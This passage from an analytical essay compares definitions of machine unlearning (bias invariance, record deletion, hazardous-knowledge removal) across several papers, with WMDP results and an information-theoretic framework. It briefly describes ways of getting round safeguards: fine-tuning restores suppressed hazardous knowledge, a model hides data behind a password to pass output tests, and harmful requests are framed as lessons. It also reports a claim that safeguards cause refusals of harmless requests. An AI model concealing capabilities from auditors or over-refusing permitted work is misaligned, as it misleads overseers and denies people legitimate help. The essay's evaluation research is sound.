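| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 2.0 |
| SKU | 65.6 | 72.8 | 69.7 | 3.1 |
| MPSelectTune | 55.6 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 1.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that names gender almost perfectly but depends on it less than the original. SKU made gender much harder to elicit without reducing the difference. So a model's ability to name the gender is a poor guide to whether it uses the gender, as with the letter screener and its table of names. The conclusion about professions probably still holds, but the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is about one percentage point, far less than a reader would expect given the fall from 100% to 55.6%.

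The conclusion about bioweapons has weaker support. In Llama 3.1, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 61.3% to 29.9%, while accuracy on ordinary science questions rose from 68.4% to 75.4%. Searching for the most revealing prompt suits this goal well, since a single successful extraction counts as failure. But all the tests used prompts, and fine-tuning has restored hazardous knowledge in other models with equally low scores. The Llama 3.1 result therefore shows only suppression under 12 types of prompt. The Llama 2 result doesn't show suppression, because the original model scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the "unlearned" one scored 25.1%.

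### One formula for attributes and records

Xu and Strohmer bring two goals together deliberately, and with more care. Their framework trains a model $f$ to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{C}(Y; S, Z) + \lambda\, I(S'; Z),$$

where $S$ is what the model releases, $S'$ is what an auditor examines, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the cost of predicting the target $Y$ badly. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much forgetting matters compared with usefulness. Everything depends on the meaning of $Z$:

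| | Removing an attribute | Removing records |
|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | The attribute, such as an applicant's gender | Which of two pools an input came from |
| $S'$ | The released score | The model's output on that input |
| Perfect success | The score reveals nothing about gender | The output reveals nothing about the pool |

For an attribute, this is the independence version of invariance. Xu and Strohmer measure usefulness separately among men and among women. Otherwise, if a larger share of the men than of the women were qualified, a score could seem useful partly because it revealed gender, which the second term is meant to prevent.

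For records, a hypothetical auditor tosses a coin. The auditor draws an input from the retained data if the coin lands heads, and from a mixed pool that also contains the data to forget if it lands tails. An observer who sees only the model's output guesses how the coin fell, and unlearning succeeds if the observer can't do better than chance.

The shared formula has advantages. The same inequality limits an observer in both cases. If $Z$ has two equally likely values and the output reveals at most 0.01 bits about it, nobody can guess $Z$ correctly more than about 56% of the time. Further processing of the output alone cannot reveal more about $Z$. An auditor can also run the coin test without a retrained model. Xu and Strohmer prove that a model that passes the test has outputs close to a retrained model's, provided that both models predict well on the retained data and the retrained model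 treats the two pools alike.

The test can miss a small forget set, though. Suppose 1% of the mixed pool is data to forget, and the model gives each of those records an output that it never gives to any other. Anyone who sees such an output knows that the coin fell on tails. But this happens in only one round in 200, so the average leak is about 0.005 bits. The paper's strictest definition would rule this out because it limits what any single output can reveal. A looser "high-probability" definition lets the developer disregard a small share of outputs, and a share of 0.5% would be enough to cover every record in the forget set.

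With these meanings of $Z$ and $S'$, the formula cannot express an adversary who retrains the model. Let $w$ be the weights and $T$ the attacker's further training. The guarantee covers anything computed from the output $f(x; w)$, but the attacker gets $f(x; T(w))$, which nobody can compute from the old output. The letter screener's scores carry no information about gender, so $I(S';Z)$ is zero, but anyone who opens the file can still read its table of names.

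The formula could take on this adversary if its symbols meant something else. Let $S'$ be the weights themselves and let $Z$ be a hazardous fact $K$. Then

$$I(T(w); K) \le I(w; K)$$

for any further training $T$ that brings in no information about $K$ of its own. Weights that reveal nothing about the fact would therefore be safe against retraining. But Xu and Strohmer consider only data, representations and predictions as possible outputs, and their algorithms estimate the leak from many outputs of one model. Estimating $I(w;K)$ would take many training runs, in imaginary worlds where the fact was different. It would also penalise a model for holding the fact in a form that no attacker could afford to extract. In practice, then, the framework unites invariance with a form of data deletion and leaves ignorance out.

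### Untraining and unlearning

Other researchers want to distinguish the different meanings of "unlearning". Four recent proposals stand out. Eleni Triantafillou co-wrote three of them, so they have more in common than their terms suggest.

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining from unlearning by analogy with training and learning. Training reduces a model's errors on particular examples, while learning means doing well on new examples of the same kind. Untraining therefore reverses the effect of particular examples, and unlearning removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples illustrate.

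Triantafillou and colleagues give several cases where the difference between untraining and unlearning matters. Some developers train with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one example can affect the model. Untraining a single example from such a model requires no change, but unlearning the concept that the example illustrates could require a large one. Corrupted data are a more practical case. Methods built for untraining can work when a developer has found every corrupted example, but the researchers point to experiments in which these methods failed badly when the developer had found only some.

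The distinction also helps to interpret a known weakness of NPO and gradient ascent, where a model may stop producing a target sentence but still paraphrase it. Triantafillou and colleagues ask whether this is a failure, since nobody has settled which problem NPO should solve. A paraphrase may be acceptable when a company has to stop a model reciting a copyrighted sentence, but it is not acceptable when the sentence is a step in making a pathogen.

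Their definition of unlearning fits ignorance fairly well but fits invariance poorly, even though they list biases among the things researchers try to unlearn. It requires a set $S^{\text{full}}$ of all the training examples that show the unwanted behaviour. If recruiters rejected 100 women for being women, the set could be those 100 decisions, though they would be hard to identify. But the age bias in Alvi and colleagues' network came from a pattern across all the photographs of film actors. No single photograph is an example of that bias, so the set is empty unless it includes every photograph that shows a person's gender. In that case it is the entire data set, and retraining without it leaves an untrained network.

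### Keeping the word for deletion

Yoon and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, would keep "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data. They sort the other uses by intent into five groups:

- making particular outputs less likely, as gradient ascent and NPO do
- scrambling representations, as RMU and circuit breaking do
- replacing one fact with another
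- training the model to refuse
- controlling a model while it runs, for example with filters

Their main argument is that a list of records is objective, whereas somebody has to decide what "forget how to make bombs" covers. This is a good reason to separate the two goals, but deletion also involves choices. Yoon and colleagues let developers compare the unlearned and retrained models either by their weights or by their outputs on a chosen set of prompts. If a developer chooses outputs, a model that reveals the data only after a password could pass. They also recommend fine-tuning tests, which might expose such a model, so their advice on testing is stricter than their definition.

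One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a large model. Proponents of separating the goals reply that a developer can use a stated substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data or a smaller retraining experiment. A developer without one should claim something else, such as non-disclosure.

None of the groups covers ignorance. Yoon and colleagues describe WMDP as a measure of "capability suppression", which is true of its standard test but doesn't fit every model that researchers assess with it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models never saw the flagged documents, so by Yoon and colleagues' definition they have unlearned those documents perfectly. That would be true even if the models could explain everything in the documents. Safety depends on whether they can, and that needs a name too.

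### Removal and output suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared at NeurIPS 2025) is written for policymakers as well as researchers. It distinguishes targeted removal, which concerns the influence of training data on a model's weights, from targeted suppression, which concerns the model's outputs.

In their example, a developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data may still have a model that draws something very like him, because such models combine what they have learned in new ways. Suppressing the outputs instead leaves the influence of the images in place. A film studio may care about little besides the outputs, while someone exercising a legal right to deletion may not care about them at all.

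In their terms, removal applies to specific items in the training data. It cannot directly target latent information, the patterns that a model picks up across many items, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. They doubt that retraining can guarantee the absence of such knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* later showed that removing enough documents can remove much of it, at least in small models and for precise facts. This is consistent with their view, which allows for an indirect effect, but it makes removing latent knowledge look more achievable than their paper suggests.

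The hazardous knowledge in a model's weights fits neither of their two categories. It isn't a particular record, and an attacker can recover it even if the model's current outputs don't show it.

Ren and colleagues use almost the same pair of words differently. They call a method's goal removal if it tries to eliminate the model's internal knowledge, and suppression if it accepts that the knowledge remains. This is closer to the distinction between ignorance and suppression. But they suggest that deletion laws may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering out harmful knowledge. The second suggestion is poor advice for a model with published weights, because a little fine-tuning can undo the suppression.

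### Capability control and alignment

The newest proposal, *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), defines capability control as limits on what a model can do that hold even when somebody tries hard to get round them. Alignment makes a model follow people's intentions and values, which depend on context. Attackers exploit that dependence, for example by presenting a harmful request as a lesson. Under capability control, detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal would be off limits in every context.

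This sorts some hard cases well. An assistant that should explain phishing to staff but not help criminals has to judge context, so that is a matter of alignment. For pathogens, a company can set a fixed limit.

Siddiqui and colleagues say that developers can impose such limits through the training data, the weights or the system around the model, and recommend using all three. Filtering data requires finding nearly every relevant document, while methods that edit the weights can sometimes work from a few examples. Filters on prompts and answers add protection only while the company runs the model itself. A model could therefore be under capability control on a company's servers and lose much of that control when the company publishes it. The definition doesn't make this explicit because it specifies no budget or level of access, although the paper warns that many methods only suppress a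 capability.

They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss from alignment training. As evidence, they cite models' refusals of harmless requests, which they blame on the safeguards. That is plausible, but they report no experiment that separates the loss caused by capability control from the rest.

### Where the proposals put the two goals

| Proposal | Distinction | Invariance, such as fair CV scores | Ignorance, such as no help with pathogens |
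|---|---|---|---|
| Triantafillou and colleagues | Untraining or unlearning | Biases appear as something to unlearn; concept erasure is a related notion with other criteria | Unlearning |
| Yoon and colleagues | Deletion or policy on behaviour | In none of the five groups | Outside machine unlearning, as "capability suppression" |
| Bogen and colleagues | Removal or output suppression | Fits neither | Partly in each |
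| Siddiqui and colleagues | Capability control or alignment | Not named; perhaps alignment | Capability control |

None of the columns in these schemes is really about invariance. A rule that gender must never affect a CV screener's score is as strict as any limit on pathogens, but the screener loses no capability by obeying it, and an attacker has nothing to extract. The proposals respond to confusion between deleting data, removing knowledge and hiding it. Reading all four would teach a developer a lot about what to require of the biology assistant, but very little about how to test the CV screener. The most useful passage for that developer is a short paragraph where Triantafillou and colleagues say that concept erasure has its own criteria.

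### Is it enough for each paper to state its setting?

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that a common vocabulary would speed up progress, because researchers could share results, choose suitable methods and measures, and see which questions are open. This is their reply to the objection that new terms are unnecessary as long as each paper says clearly what problem it studies. They admit that coordinating definitions across a large and fast-growing literature would be a major undertaking.

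The case studies support that reply up to a point. Guo and colleagues gave a formal definition of attribute unlearning, and Nag and colleagues described their data and measures in detail. A careful reader can find the slips because both papers state their settings. But the researchers still drew conclusions that their tests couldn't support. Reviewers can have the same problem, and Triantafillou and colleagues complain that some ask for measures that don't fit a paper's goal.

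Another objection is that suitable names already exist, such as "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues answer that these names don't make clear whether they describe the algorithm's input or its result. Giving an unlearning algorithm a few records may remove nothing, the influence of those records, or an entire concept. Yoon and colleagues are more willing to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that each qualifier added to it comes with a particular guarantee and a standard of comparison.

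New terms can also add confusion, as these two papers show. Yoon and colleagues reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of specified data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing concepts and behaviours, for which Yoon and colleagues want a different term. If both proposals gained followers, "unlearning" would have two opposite official meanings, and readers would have to check which one each paper used.

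The practical disagreement is smaller than this suggests. Triantafillou and colleagues end by asking authors to state precisely which problem they are addressing, which would nearly meet the first objection. A paper could do so without the word "unlearning", for example by reporting that swapping the name on a CV changed 3 decisions in 10,000, or that an attacker with 400 hazardous examples and 150 steps of fine-tuning got no more from the model than from one never trained on the subject.
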